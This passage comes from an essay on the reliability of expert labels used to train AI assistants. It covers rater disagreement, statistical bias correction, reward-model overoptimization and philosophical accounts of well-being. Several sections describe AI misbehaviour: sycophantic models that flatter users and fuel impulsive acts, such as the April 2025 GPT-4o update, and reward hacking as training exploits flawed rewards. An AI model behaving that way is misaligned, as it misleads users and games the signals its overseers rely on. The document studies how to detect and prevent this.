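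### How often experts agree about AI answers

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, contains one of the largest sets of repeated expert judgements of AI. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, who decided whether answers met criteria such as advising emergency care when necessary. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. They passed 77% of answers, so two physicians with unrelated verdicts would agree about 65% of the time. Since nearly every case had two graders, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is roughly (0.775 − 0.646)/(1 − 0.646) = 0.36. If each case has a right verdict, at least one physician was wrong in every disagreement, so at least 11% of the judgements were wrong.

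Some of this disagreement seems to come from missing information. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user's question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% of cases where another panel had found no uncertainty. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the question was clear but the medicine was uncertain. This suggests that a developer could improve experts' labels by asking users for more details before the experts judge the cases. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and questions that lack context may be harder to judge for other reasons.

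Much of the rest could come from individual physicians judging the same case differently on different occasions. No physician graded the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas can't separate this from lasting differences of opinion between physicians. They cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with abnormal cells and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

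*ClinConsensus* (2026) had two separate groups of physicians apply checklists to the same 5,750 answers from Chinese medical models. Agreement was substantial but uneven. Many disputed answers were plausible but left something important unstated, such as when to seek emergency care. A physician who fills in the missing step mentally may pass an answer that a patient would misunderstand, so agreement between physicians doesn't show that patients will know what to do.

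Agreement outside medicine is also moderate. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI asked professionals to compare AI and human work, such as legal or engineering documents, on tasks from their own occupations. Each comparison took over an hour on average, yet agreement between the graders was 70.8%. An automated grader's agreement with them was 65.7%.

These percentages are generous, because the measure gives half credit when one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner. Graders who picked winners at random would agree half the time. If that is the right chance level, agreement corrected for chance is (0.708 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.42 for the professionals and 0.31 for the automated grader. The chance level is higher when one side usually wins, which may partly explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models. *GDPval* argues that kappa and similar statistics are less suited to its three ordered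 scores, but Krippendorff's alpha has a version for ordered ratings.

Studies with rating scales often report the intraclass correlation, which can be much higher for an average of several experts than for one. If one expert's ratings have a correlation of r, the average of k experts has a correlation of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), the correlation was 0.53 to 0.57 for a single rater of simulated hearing consultations, and 0.69 to 0.73 for the average of two. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports 0.748 to 0.940 for the average of five experts. By the same formula, the correlation for one of those experts would be about 0.37 to 0.76. The single-rater figure is the relevant one for a developer who plans to buy one expert label per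 chat.

The correlation also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. For example, if the experts' errors have a variance of 1, the single-rater correlation is 0.8 when the true quality of the answers has a variance of 4, and 0.5 when it has a variance of 1. In the traditional medicine study, the correlation was 0.903 for AI systems' prescriptions and 0.668 for doctors'. The experts may have agreed more about the AI prescriptions, or those prescriptions may have varied more in quality.

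Experts who disagree about individual answers can still agree on which system is better. All four raters in the audiology study preferred the AI consultations on every quality they scored, and the AI received the higher score in 107 of 115 pairs. Random errors can't explain such a one-sided result, but it could come from a preference the raters shared, such as valuing thoroughness more than patients do.

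The disagreement was worse among psychiatrists. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three of them to score 360 AI replies on eight qualities after a 90-minute training session. No quality had a single-rater correlation above 0.295. Of the risks, the psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations, second most about replies that might support suicidal thoughts, and least about replies that might punish behaviour linked to ADHD.

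The psychiatrists differed most on boundaries, which covers how clearly the AI states its limitations and had the correlation of 0.087 mentioned earlier. One psychiatrist gave 2 out of 5 to 92% of the replies because they didn't remind the user that the assistant was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The second psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. Averaging the two scores gives a 3, which matches neither standard.

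Jafari and colleagues conclude from interviews that the psychiatrists had coherent but incompatible views of good care. The psychiatrists were interviewed after scoring, so they may have made their reasons sound more coherent than they had been at the time. But carelessness would not easily explain the near-constant gap between two raters. A clearer definition might make the scores agree, though someone would first have to decide which standard serves users.

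### Whether experts want what users want

Economists face the same problem when they use experts to work out what everyone would buy if well informed. Bart Bronnenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, studied American households' purchases of headache remedies. Store brands contain the same active ingredients as national brands and cost less. Pharmacists chose the national brand only 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average consumer. For staples such as salt and sugar, national brands' share of spending was 12 percentage points lower among chefs than among similar people who weren't chefs. Bronnenberg and colleagues take these gaps as evidence that many other shoppers pay extra by mistake.

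Hunt Allcott, Benjamin Lockwood and Dmitry Taubinsky (2019) applied the idea to sugary drinks in *Regressive Sin Taxes*. They estimated that American households would buy roughly a third less if they had perfect self-control and knew as much about nutrition as dietitians and nutritionists do.

Both estimates assume that experts and other people have the same tastes, at least after researchers adjust for measured differences. Suppose the average household drinks 100 litres of sugary drinks a year and the average dietitian's household drinks 65. If their tastes are the same, ordinary households drink 35 litres by mistake. But if dietitians would drink 15 litres less even without their training, because they like sweet drinks less, the mistake is only 20 litres. The purchases look the same in both cases:

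difference in purchases = other people's mistakes + difference in tastes

The gap between an expert's label and a user's combines differences in knowledge and differences in taste. The assumption that it reflects only knowledge is safest for headache remedies, because two pills with the same ingredient leave little room for taste. It is much weaker for advice about whether to leave a job, where people reasonably differ over how much they value money, security and free time.

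Researchers can test part of the assumption by comparing experts with people of similar income, age and family size, as Bronnenberg and colleagues did. This makes income a less likely explanation for why chefs buy store-brand salt. It can't rule out the influence of tastes that led people into the profession. For example, someone who becomes a dietitian may have cared unusually strongly about health since childhood.

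Allcott and colleagues surveyed people about how much they would enjoy various drinks if health didn't matter, and how important staying healthy was to them. They then compared people who gave similar answers but knew different amounts about nutrition. This comparison adjusts for tastes only as well as the answers capture them. Training may also change tastes, so the choices of a dietitian who has come to dislike cola may no longer show what a well-informed cola lover would choose.

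Another test is to compare purchases outside the experts' field. If pharmacists also bought more store-brand biscuits than other people, they might just be thrifty. If they bought store brands only for medicines, knowledge would be a better explanation. But even then, pharmacists could differ from other people in how they feel about taking medicine.

A developer could adapt these tests by giving experts and users simple choices that need no expertise, such as one between a secure job and a riskier job with a higher salary. If the two groups choose differently when both fully understand the options, their labels for career advice will probably differ for reasons other than knowledge. Similar choices would be encouraging, but the groups might still disagree on matters the questions didn't cover, such as when a difficult conversation with a partner is worth the pain.

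Experts' labels can be wrong about individual users even if the two groups have the same tastes on average. Suppose half of users prefer security and half prefer higher pay, and experts divide in the same way. The experts' choices would then correctly predict how many people would take each job if fully informed, which is what economists estimating a market need. But a developer needs to know what each user wants, and an expert who judges a randomly chosen user's chat by the expert's own preference will match the user's only half the time.

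Extra information about the user may not solve this. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 21 computer scientists tried an AI system that writes personalized research reports. The system inferred their interests from papers they chose, proposed ways to tailor each report, and then wrote it. Users were satisfied with 73% of what it produced.

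The researchers then asked four language models to predict which outputs each user had liked. The models had the same context as the user, including the papers, and six worked examples. The researchers matched each disliked output with two that the same user liked, so always guessing "liked" would be right two thirds of the time. None of the models did significantly better than this baseline. One of the two was always the liked output closest in style to the disliked one, which made the task harder. Human experts might do better than language models.

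A developer could run the same test with the experts who supply the informed labels. An expert who failed to predict a user's satisfaction might not know what the user wanted, or might have noticed an error that the user missed. To tell these apart, the developer could ask the expert to predict the user's priorities, such as whether pay or job security matters more, and compare the prediction with what the user says. Users can be wrong about whether advice is accurate, but they are much better placed than a stranger to know which of two jobs they would rather have.

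## Correcting labels with a small checked sample and rechecking after training

Following users for a year, or paying several experts to judge each answer, costs too much to do for every label in a training set. A developer can instead do one of these for a small random sample, measure how far the informed labels differ from the results, and correct the whole set by that amount. The correction holds only for the assistant that produced the sampled answers, so the developer needs a new sample after training changes the assistant.

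### Measuring the bias that remains

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, devised a method for scientists who have many cheap predictions from a machine-learning system and only a few reliable measurements. The method doesn't assume that the predictions are accurate, so informed labels can take the place of the predictions, and criterion values can take the place of the measurements. To estimate an average, the developer calculates:

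corrected average = average label in the large set − average of (label − criterion) in the checked sample

Angelopoulos and colleagues call the subtracted term the rectifier. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator".

Suppose informed raters approve 70% of 10,000 answers. The developer draws another 400 answers at random from the same source and gets both an informed label and a criterion value for each.

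| | Criterion: good answer | Criterion: bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raters approve | 244 | 40 |
| Raters reject | 8 | 108 |

The raters approve 284 of the 400 (71%), but 252 (63%) are good. False approvals make up 10% of the sample and false rejections 2%, so the approval rate is 8 points too high. Subtracting 8 points from the large set's 70% approval rate gives a corrected rate of 62%.

The margin of error has two parts, one from each set. In the checked sample, label minus criterion is 1 in 10% of cases, −1 in 2% and 0 in the rest, which gives a variance of 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.1136. The labels in the large set have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The 95% margin is therefore:

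1.96 × √(0.1136/400 + 0.21/10,000) = 0.034, or 3.4 points

If the developer ignored the large set and used only the 400 criterion values, the estimate would be 63% plus or minus 4.7 points. Reducing the margin to 3.4 points that way would take about 760 checked cases. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small sample, so labelling another 10,000 answers would hardly help. Checking 1,600 cases instead of 400 would cut the margin to 1.9 points.

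The developer can also use these figures to test the strong claim that informed labels have no systematic error. The 95% interval for the bias runs from 4.7 to 11.3 points, which excludes zero, so the labels fail this test. They could still satisfy the weak claim, which the developer can check by collecting naive labels on the same 400 answers.

The large set can also make the estimate less precise. Suppose false approvals make up 25% of the sample and false rejections 17%. The bias is still 8 points, but the margin grows to 6.4 points, wider than the 4.7 from the checked cases alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the labels a weight between 0 and 1, chosen from the data. Here the weight would be about 0.06, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the criterion values. In the original example, the weight would be about 0.76, and the margin would shrink slightly, to 3.2 points.

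Choosing a weight also takes data. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that, for normally distributed data, the weighted method beats using the checked cases alone only if the correlation between label and criterion exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of checked cases. That threshold is 0.05 with 400 checked cases and 0.28 with 15. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes software that won't report corrected results from fewer than 15 checked cases.

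### What breaks the correction

The checked cases have to be a random sample, and follow-up surveys rarely produce one. Suppose users who received bad advice that the raters approved are half as likely to reply as everyone else. Only 20 of the 40 false approvals in the example then appear among the replies, and the estimated bias falls from 8 points to about 3, so the developer reports a corrected rate of 67% instead of 62%. Song and colleagues recommend comparing the checked cases with the rest, but that wouldn't reveal the problem here, because the raters' approval rates are nearly the same, at 69% for the answers with replies and 70% for the large set.

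Refinements of the method don't solve this. Song and colleagues tested five versions on housing data after making expensive houses more likely to enter the checked sample. All five gave biased estimates, and so did an ordinary analysis of the checked cases. The problem is easier to solve when selection depends only on things the developer has recorded, such as the topic of the conversation. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) proposes estimates for samples that differ from the large set in this way.

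The developer also can't check the labels on cases that helped to produce them. Song and colleagues trained a price-predicting model partly on the cases they later used to check it. For three of the four quantities they estimated, their 90% intervals contained the true value only about half the time. A developer would make a similar mistake by rewriting the raters' instructions until the labels matched the criterion on the 400 cases, then reporting the bias on those same cases.

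If the criterion is biased, the corrected rate will be biased too. For example, if the criterion shares half of the raters' false approvals, the corrected rate is again 67%, and its margin of error shrinks because the labels and the criterion agree more often.

A single correction may be right on average but wrong for each type of question, even with a random sample and a sound criterion. Suppose half the answers concern shopping, where the labels have no bias, and half concern personal problems, where they are 16 points too generous. Subtracting the average bias of 8 points from every score makes the shopping answers look worse than they are and the personal ones better. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) calculates the correction separately for each type of question, since a judge may be accurate about the capital of France but much less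 accurate about the best way to cook a hamburger. However, each type then needs its own checked cases. If the developer spreads 400 checks evenly over 20 topics, the margin of error for the bias in any one topic is about 15 points.

A more basic limit is that the method corrects the overall rate, not the individual labels. The developer learns that about 14% of approvals are false but not which ones, so a reward model trained on the labels will still learn from the false ones. Subtracting a constant from every score wouldn't change the training, because the standard reward model depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) notes that a judge's bias does little harm to an estimated average if it is the same for every case. The same is true of training, which is harmed mainly by bias towards particular kinds of answer.

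### Why a check before training doesn't last

A random sample shows how well labels match users' interests on the answers the assistant gives now. Training then makes high-scoring answers more common, including some that were too rare to appear in the sample. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers:

| Answer | True acceptability | Appeal unrelated to quality | Reward (60% first column, 40% second) |
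|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 (rare at first) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward ranks the two common answers correctly, so it would look good in a check before training. If the third answer appeared once in a thousand responses, a random sample of 400 would have a 67% chance of missing it. But the third answer has the highest reward, so hard enough training will make it the usual answer.

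Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead of people. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised an assistant against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores continued to rise.

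One way they optimised was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The gold score then followed the formula:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the assistant's answers have moved from their starting point. α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how quickly the improvement wears off. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers, and returns to its starting value at d = 4. Larger reward models and more labels both delayed the decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

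Random errors probably can't explain the fall. If a reward is the true value plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance, half of every gain in reward is real, so the true value rises more slowly than the reward but doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the reward model scoring answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, longer answers may have been better in the training data, but the assistant eventually writes answers so long that quality stops improving.

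Collecting fresh labels during training helps with that, and Gao and colleagues' formulas predict a larger benefit the further training moves the assistant. But they studied only the gap between a reward model and the labels, and they acknowledge another gap between the labels and what people want. If informed raters approve flattering answers too readily, fresh labels from the same raters will repeat the mistake, and only fresh criterion values can expose it.

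### What later work has added

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how much training a given number of labels can support. In their theory, the greatest possible improvement grows in proportion to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Once K passes roughly log M, further training brings no improvement and risks making the assistant worse. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the predicted curve fitted the results well.

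Extra labels help little because of the logarithm. Collecting 300,000 comparisons instead of 600, or 500 times as many, only doubles log M and, by the bare formula, raises the greatest possible improvement by about 40%. Even this is a best case, because the simulated labels contained at most random errors. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human preferences.

Biased labels add a separate problem. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse it in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* for assistants that agree with a user's false belief. In the idealised form of RLHF they study, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of training (not the β in Gao and colleagues' formula), and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose an assistant agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing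 answers get 1 point more reward than corrections. After training, it agrees 40% of the time if β = 1 and 83% of the time if β = 3.

When training is light, only the average rewards matter, and sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. But when training is strong, a few extreme scores can decide the outcome. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of the agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% score 4. Agreeing answers average 0.2, so the reward seems to favour honesty. Sycophancy falls from 20% to 17% with β = 0.5, but rises to 84% with β = 2. A developer who checked the assistant early in training would see an improvement and might have no reason to expect the reversal.

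Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common in their experiments and changed the assistant's behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. The penalty can only correct a bias that someone has already identified and can detect.

The old correction can also be wrong after training. Raters in the example approved 40 of the 148 bad answers, or 27%. Wen and colleagues saw false approvals rise by 24 points on their reading task, and the same rise here would take the rate to 51%. If the assistant is no better than before, with 62% of its answers good, raters would approve 79% of all its answers. Subtracting the old 8 points gives 71%, so the developer would wrongly report a 9-point improvement.

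Researchers disagree about whether a correction based on one set of answers stays accurate on another. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) presents a correction that does, given an assumption about the judge that it describes as realistic. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that sharing a correction across models can fail. It adds that even a correction made for one model can be biased if the model's answers have changed since the check, and that the usual diagnostics can miss this bias. The warning seems the better guide for an assistant trained against the labels, because such training favours answers that the judge overrates. In the shopping experiment, for instance, immediate ratings tracked utility for one trained chatbot but had no detectable relationship with it for the other.

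Checking more of the old answers doesn't help. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) gives the example of a program that identifies clothes in photographs. No number of checks on upright photographs could show, to the required precision, how the program would do on photographs rotated by 20 degrees, but checking some of the rotated ones could.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, within days of its release and published two accounts of what went wrong. The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy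 in check.

Before release, OpenAI ran its standard automated evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, comparing the ratings, preferences and usage of a small number of users who tried the new model with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable evaluation and A/B test results, despite the testers' vague warning.

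The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving acceptably. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test couldn't be an independent check because it relied partly on the same kind of rating as the new reward. If people give a thumbs up to flattery, a model trained to earn thumbs up will also do well in a test that counts them. The testers' impressions came from a different source, but OpenAI had not decided beforehand what kind of complaint would stop a release.

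The episode is weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy than about the checks. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, published no figures, and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs ratings to see whether the sycophancy went away. The ratings were also naive labels, so the episode doesn't show that informed labels would have failed the same way.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help when users eventually discover that advice was bad, but some of the misled Claude users described earlier kept believing what they had been told. In its second account, OpenAI went further, promising to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

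### A checklist for developers

A report on a set of informed labels should include:

- the claim, the users it covers, the criterion, and the date on which the developer settled them;
- the exact version of the assistant that produced the outputs;
- how the developer chose the checked cases, how many have no criterion value, and what the result would be if all of those had gone well or all had gone badly;
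- the number of false approvals and false rejections, for naive and informed labels on the same cases;
- the corrected rate next to the estimate from the checked cases alone, as Song and colleagues recommend, since a large difference suggests that the sample isn't representative;
- the bias, with its margin of error, for each topic, user group and kind of answer named in advance;
- whether anyone used the checked cases to train the raters or the reward model.

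The developer should recheck at preset points during training and again on the finished model, with all its changes combined. They should also recheck when the raters' instructions or sources change, and when the model is released, because real users may ask different questions. Each recheck needs new criterion values for a random sample of the current model's answers. A separate sample of the highest-reward answers is also worth checking, since errors that training has exploited are likely to be there. Two checks the size of the one in the example, one before training and one after, would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 7 percentage points in the share of good answers, but would often miss a smaller fall.

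The developer should write down the limits before seeing any results, and act on them as follows:

- If the interval for the bias excludes zero, or is too wide to rule out a bias that would matter, stop describing the labels as bias-corrected. They may still be useful for estimating an average, with the correction applied.
- If the informed labels are no more accurate than naive labels on the same cases, stop using them as a replacement.
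- If false approvals are more common for a kind of answer that training could multiply, such as flattery, stop training on the labels, even if the average bias is close to zero.
- If approval rises during training while the criterion stays level or falls, stop the run and go back to the last version that passed.
- If a user group named in advance does worse than its limit allows, stop using the labels for that group, whatever the average shows.
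- If expert testers report a problem that none of the criteria measures, hold the release until someone has measured it.

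## Whether any criterion can settle that a label is bias-corrected

Every limit on that checklist concerns bias relative to a criterion the developer chose. If raters approve 8 points more answers than the criterion does, those 8 points are bias only if the criterion shows what serves users. A sceptic can turn this into an argument against the strong claim, that informed labels have no systematic error:

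1. To show that a label is free of bias, a developer has to compare it with a measure of the user's interests.
2. Every such measure depends on a view of what those interests are.
3. So the comparison is only as good as that view.

The developer could try to test the view too, but that would take another measure, which would depend on another view. Psychologists faced the same regress when they tried to validate personality tests. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) borrow the phrase "infinite frustration" to describe checking each criterion against a more fundamental one.

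The second premise is hard to deny. A developer who measures users' salaries counts money and ignores free time, and one who measures satisfaction ignores whether users' beliefs are true. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, the philosopher Alexandrova says that scientists can't define well-being, health or freedom without judging what is good. She argues that they should keep making claims about such things, but need principles for doing so.

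The conclusion matters less than it seems to, because rival views of people's interests often agree about a particular case. Someone who wants an 8K television and pays for one that isn't 8K is worse off whether their interests consist in pleasure or in getting what they want. A developer can rely on the technician's inspection without choosing between those views. Even critics of the idea that people have "true" preferences accept some cases like this. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give the example of energy suppliers that sell identical products at different prices. Customers often fail to pick the cheapest, and few people would object to calling that a mistake.

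The argument also makes a set of labels harder to defend than to reject. If informed raters regularly approve false promises of 8K, their labels have a systematic error on any sensible view, and the strong claim is false. To establish the claim, the developer would have to rule out such errors for every kind of answer, including those on which the views differ.

### Mistakes about means and changes in ends

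Information can flip a label by changing either of two kinds of judgement. Bernheim, one of the economists who ran the study of compound interest, distinguishes direct judgements, about things people want for their own sake, from indirect judgements, about ways of getting them. In his example, Norma prefers bananas to apples and apples to pears. She picks a yellow box of pears over a red box of apples because she wrongly remembers that the yellow box contains bananas. If she looked inside again, she would switch to the red box. Her ranking of the fruits would stay the same, so the switch would correct an error, and anyone could confirm this by opening the boxes.

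Other flips come from a change in what the person wants. Suppose a lawyer asks an assistant whether to accept a partnership that pays $60,000 a year more but will cost her 150 free evenings. She values a free evening at $300, so she would lose $45,000 worth of evenings and come out $15,000 ahead. The assistant advises her to accept, and she approves. Either of two changes could make her mark the same advice down later:

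| | Evenings lost | Value of an evening | Net value of the partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her first judgement | 150 | $300 | +$15,000 |
| She learns how many evenings partners really work | 250 | $300 | −$15,000 |
| She comes to value her evenings more | 150 | $500 | −$15,000 |

The flip looks the same whether she revised the number of evenings or the value of an evening. The firm's time sheets can show that her first label was wrong if she revised the number. But if she revised the value, she had no facts wrong at first, and no record will show whether $300 or $500 is right, so an answer key can't settle it. The other four criteria require someone to choose a goal, an outcome, a time to ask or a panel of experts, and that choice will usually favour either her earlier self or her later one.

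A developer can tell the two kinds of flip apart by asking raters for both figures each time, though the line between them isn't always sharp. Bernheim points out that if people ultimately want mental states, such as satisfaction, then even a choice between fruits is an indirect judgement. The lawyer's $300 may have been a poor forecast of how much she would enjoy an evening at home, in which case her reports on actual evenings would help to correct it. A sceptic could reply that nearly all judgements are then indirect, and that people are too bad at reasoning for any of them to count. Bernheim answers that behavioural research has found problems only in limited areas.

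### What a fully informed self would want

One way to choose between the earlier lawyer and the later one is to appeal to a version of her who knows everything relevant. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they were fully and vividly informed about themselves and their situation and made no errors of reasoning. Norlin (1995), reviewing the debate, frames the question as what one's "Ideal Advisor" would have one pursue. This account suits informed labels well, because an informed rater is closer to the advisor than an uninformed one.

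A rater who applied Railton's account would have to ask what an informed person would want for the user, which is a harder question than which television the rater would choose. A fully informed version of the television shopper would have a professional reviewer's eye for contrast and might want a better screen for themselves, but might not want the actual shopper, who can't see the difference, to pay for one.

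Don Loeb, a critic of such accounts, attributes much of their appeal to ordinary cases in which a desire formed with more information seems an improvement on the earlier one. Many of these cases resemble the shopper's, where the information corrects a mistake about means. They give us good reason to trust better-informed people about televisions, but less reason to trust their view of how much an evening is worth.

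Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To compare possible lives, the advisor would need to know what each is like from the inside, and some lives feel as they do partly because the person living them doesn't know the alternatives. A former partner in a city firm can't experience village life as someone who never left the village does. If the advisor sampled the lives in sequence, the earlier ones would change how the later ones felt. If the advisor forgot each life before starting the next, it is unclear how one person could weigh them all once the memories returned.

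A developer could use labels to test a small version of this problem by giving informed raters the same interviews with people who accepted partnerships and people who declined them, in random order. If 60% of raters favour declining after one order and 40% after the other, the information alone doesn't determine what informed raters want. Equal percentages would suggest that order doesn't matter, but other changes to how the interviews are presented still could.

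Connie Rosati asks why the advisor's verdict should count for the actual person. According to Norlin, Rosati holds that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, describes a related objection, that the account identifies people with their present motives and so can't properly address what kind of person to be. The lawyer, for example, may be ambitious and wish she weren't. Beaulieu replies that such ideals are part of a person's motivation, so an informed self could take them into account. If that is right, a developer who asks users only for their goals leaves out ideals that the raters need to know about.

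An advisor is also limited in what they can sensibly want for someone who knows less. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, considers four readings of Railton's account and finds three inadequate. He argues that my informed self can't want me to have a desire that would be irrational for me, so it can reasonably want for me only what is supported by information it could reliably convey to me. Suppose an expert rater knows that the lawyer's firm is about to collapse and prefers a reply that tells her to resign at once, without giving reasons. The advice is correct, but a rater who judges only correctness will miss that she has no more reason to follow it than she would if the assistant were guessing.

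### Whether people have hidden true preferences

Some economists treat a person's inconsistent choices as errors that hide their true preferences. They reconstruct what the person would have chosen without the errors and use the result as a standard of welfare. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Someone who calls a label bias-corrected often makes the same assumption, that the right judgement already existed and the bias hid it.

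Infante and colleagues doubt that there is always an unbiased preference to uncover. They cite an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the cash, so the difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

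They then imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner knows what each food would do for his health and how much he would enjoy it. If those facts don't determine which is better for him overall, he can take the one at the front, as Joe does, without breaking any rule of reasoning. Removing every error from Joe's thinking would then not reveal a hidden preference for fruit. Infante and colleagues think that purification relies on an imaginary "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, surrounded by a shell of ordinary psychology.

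If they are right, a rater with all the evidence could still prefer whichever of two replies comes first. A developer could show each pair in both orders and average the results. Averaging would make the labels more stable, but that stability wouldn't show that the rater had a preference all along.

The dispute is partly about who holds the view that people have an inner rational agent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that Hausman doesn't fully endorse it. Sugden still maintains, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, that most work on welfare in behavioural economics relies on it. He treats people's opportunities as more basic than their welfare, which would suggest asking whether an assistant left users with more options they might want. That test avoids ranking the options, but it gives little help to a lawyer who wants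 to know which one to take.

Bernheim agrees that true preferences may not exist. He thinks people probably weigh the different parts of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, and that the weights can depend on the context. He also warns that economists reason in a circle when they identify mistakes as departures from true preferences, then infer true preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes. He still judges welfare by people's choices. His method sets aside choices that rest on a misunderstanding of the options, then looks for consistency among the rest. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

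Suppose one person gave both valuations of the mug, and neither rested on a misunderstanding. Under Bernheim's rule, the mug is worth at least $3.12 and at most $7.12 to them. Buying it for $2 would make them better off and buying it for $10 would make them worse off, but the rule doesn't determine whether they would be better or worse off buying it for $5.

A developer could apply the rule by presenting each pair of answers to informed raters in several accurate ways and keeping only the labels that never reverse. The developer would have to record the other pairs as undetermined instead of forcing a choice. Dropping those pairs from training wouldn't remove the problem, because the reward model would still usually score one answer higher than the other.

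Even this approach still needs the second premise. Someone has to decide which choices deserve respect, and Bernheim starts from the principle that each of us is the best judge of our own well-being. He accepts that his notion of welfare may fall short of a philosophical ideal but defends it as useful in practice.

### Interests that don't depend wholly on preference

Hausman rejects the idea that getting what one prefers is what makes a life go well. As Infante and colleagues explain, he treats preferences as evidence about well-being, and that evidence is good when people are well informed and choosing for their own benefit. Both conditions can fail. For example, someone who gives away their savings may be well informed but choosing for other people's sake. If an assistant helped with the donation, an informed rater who respects the choice and one who considers only the donor's welfare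 could give the assistant opposite labels without either being wrong about the facts.

On objective accounts of well-being, some things, such as friendship or knowledge, can be good for people whether or not they want them. These accounts can still take preferences into account. Sobel, in *On the Subjectivity of Welfare*, thinks it would be hard to maintain that attitudes never matter, and gives ice cream flavours as an obvious case where they do. A developer who accepts an objective account could defer to users about ice cream but mark down advice that leaves them friendless, even if they are happy with the advice.

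It is hard to decide when to stop deferring to a person's own judgment. Bernheim objects that an analyst who weighs the parts of someone's life differently from that person only has a different opinion, and has no objective ground for overruling them. A defender of an objective account could answer that deferring to the person is also an opinion about value. Information about televisions or law firms won't resolve that disagreement.

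### Validation through a pattern of results

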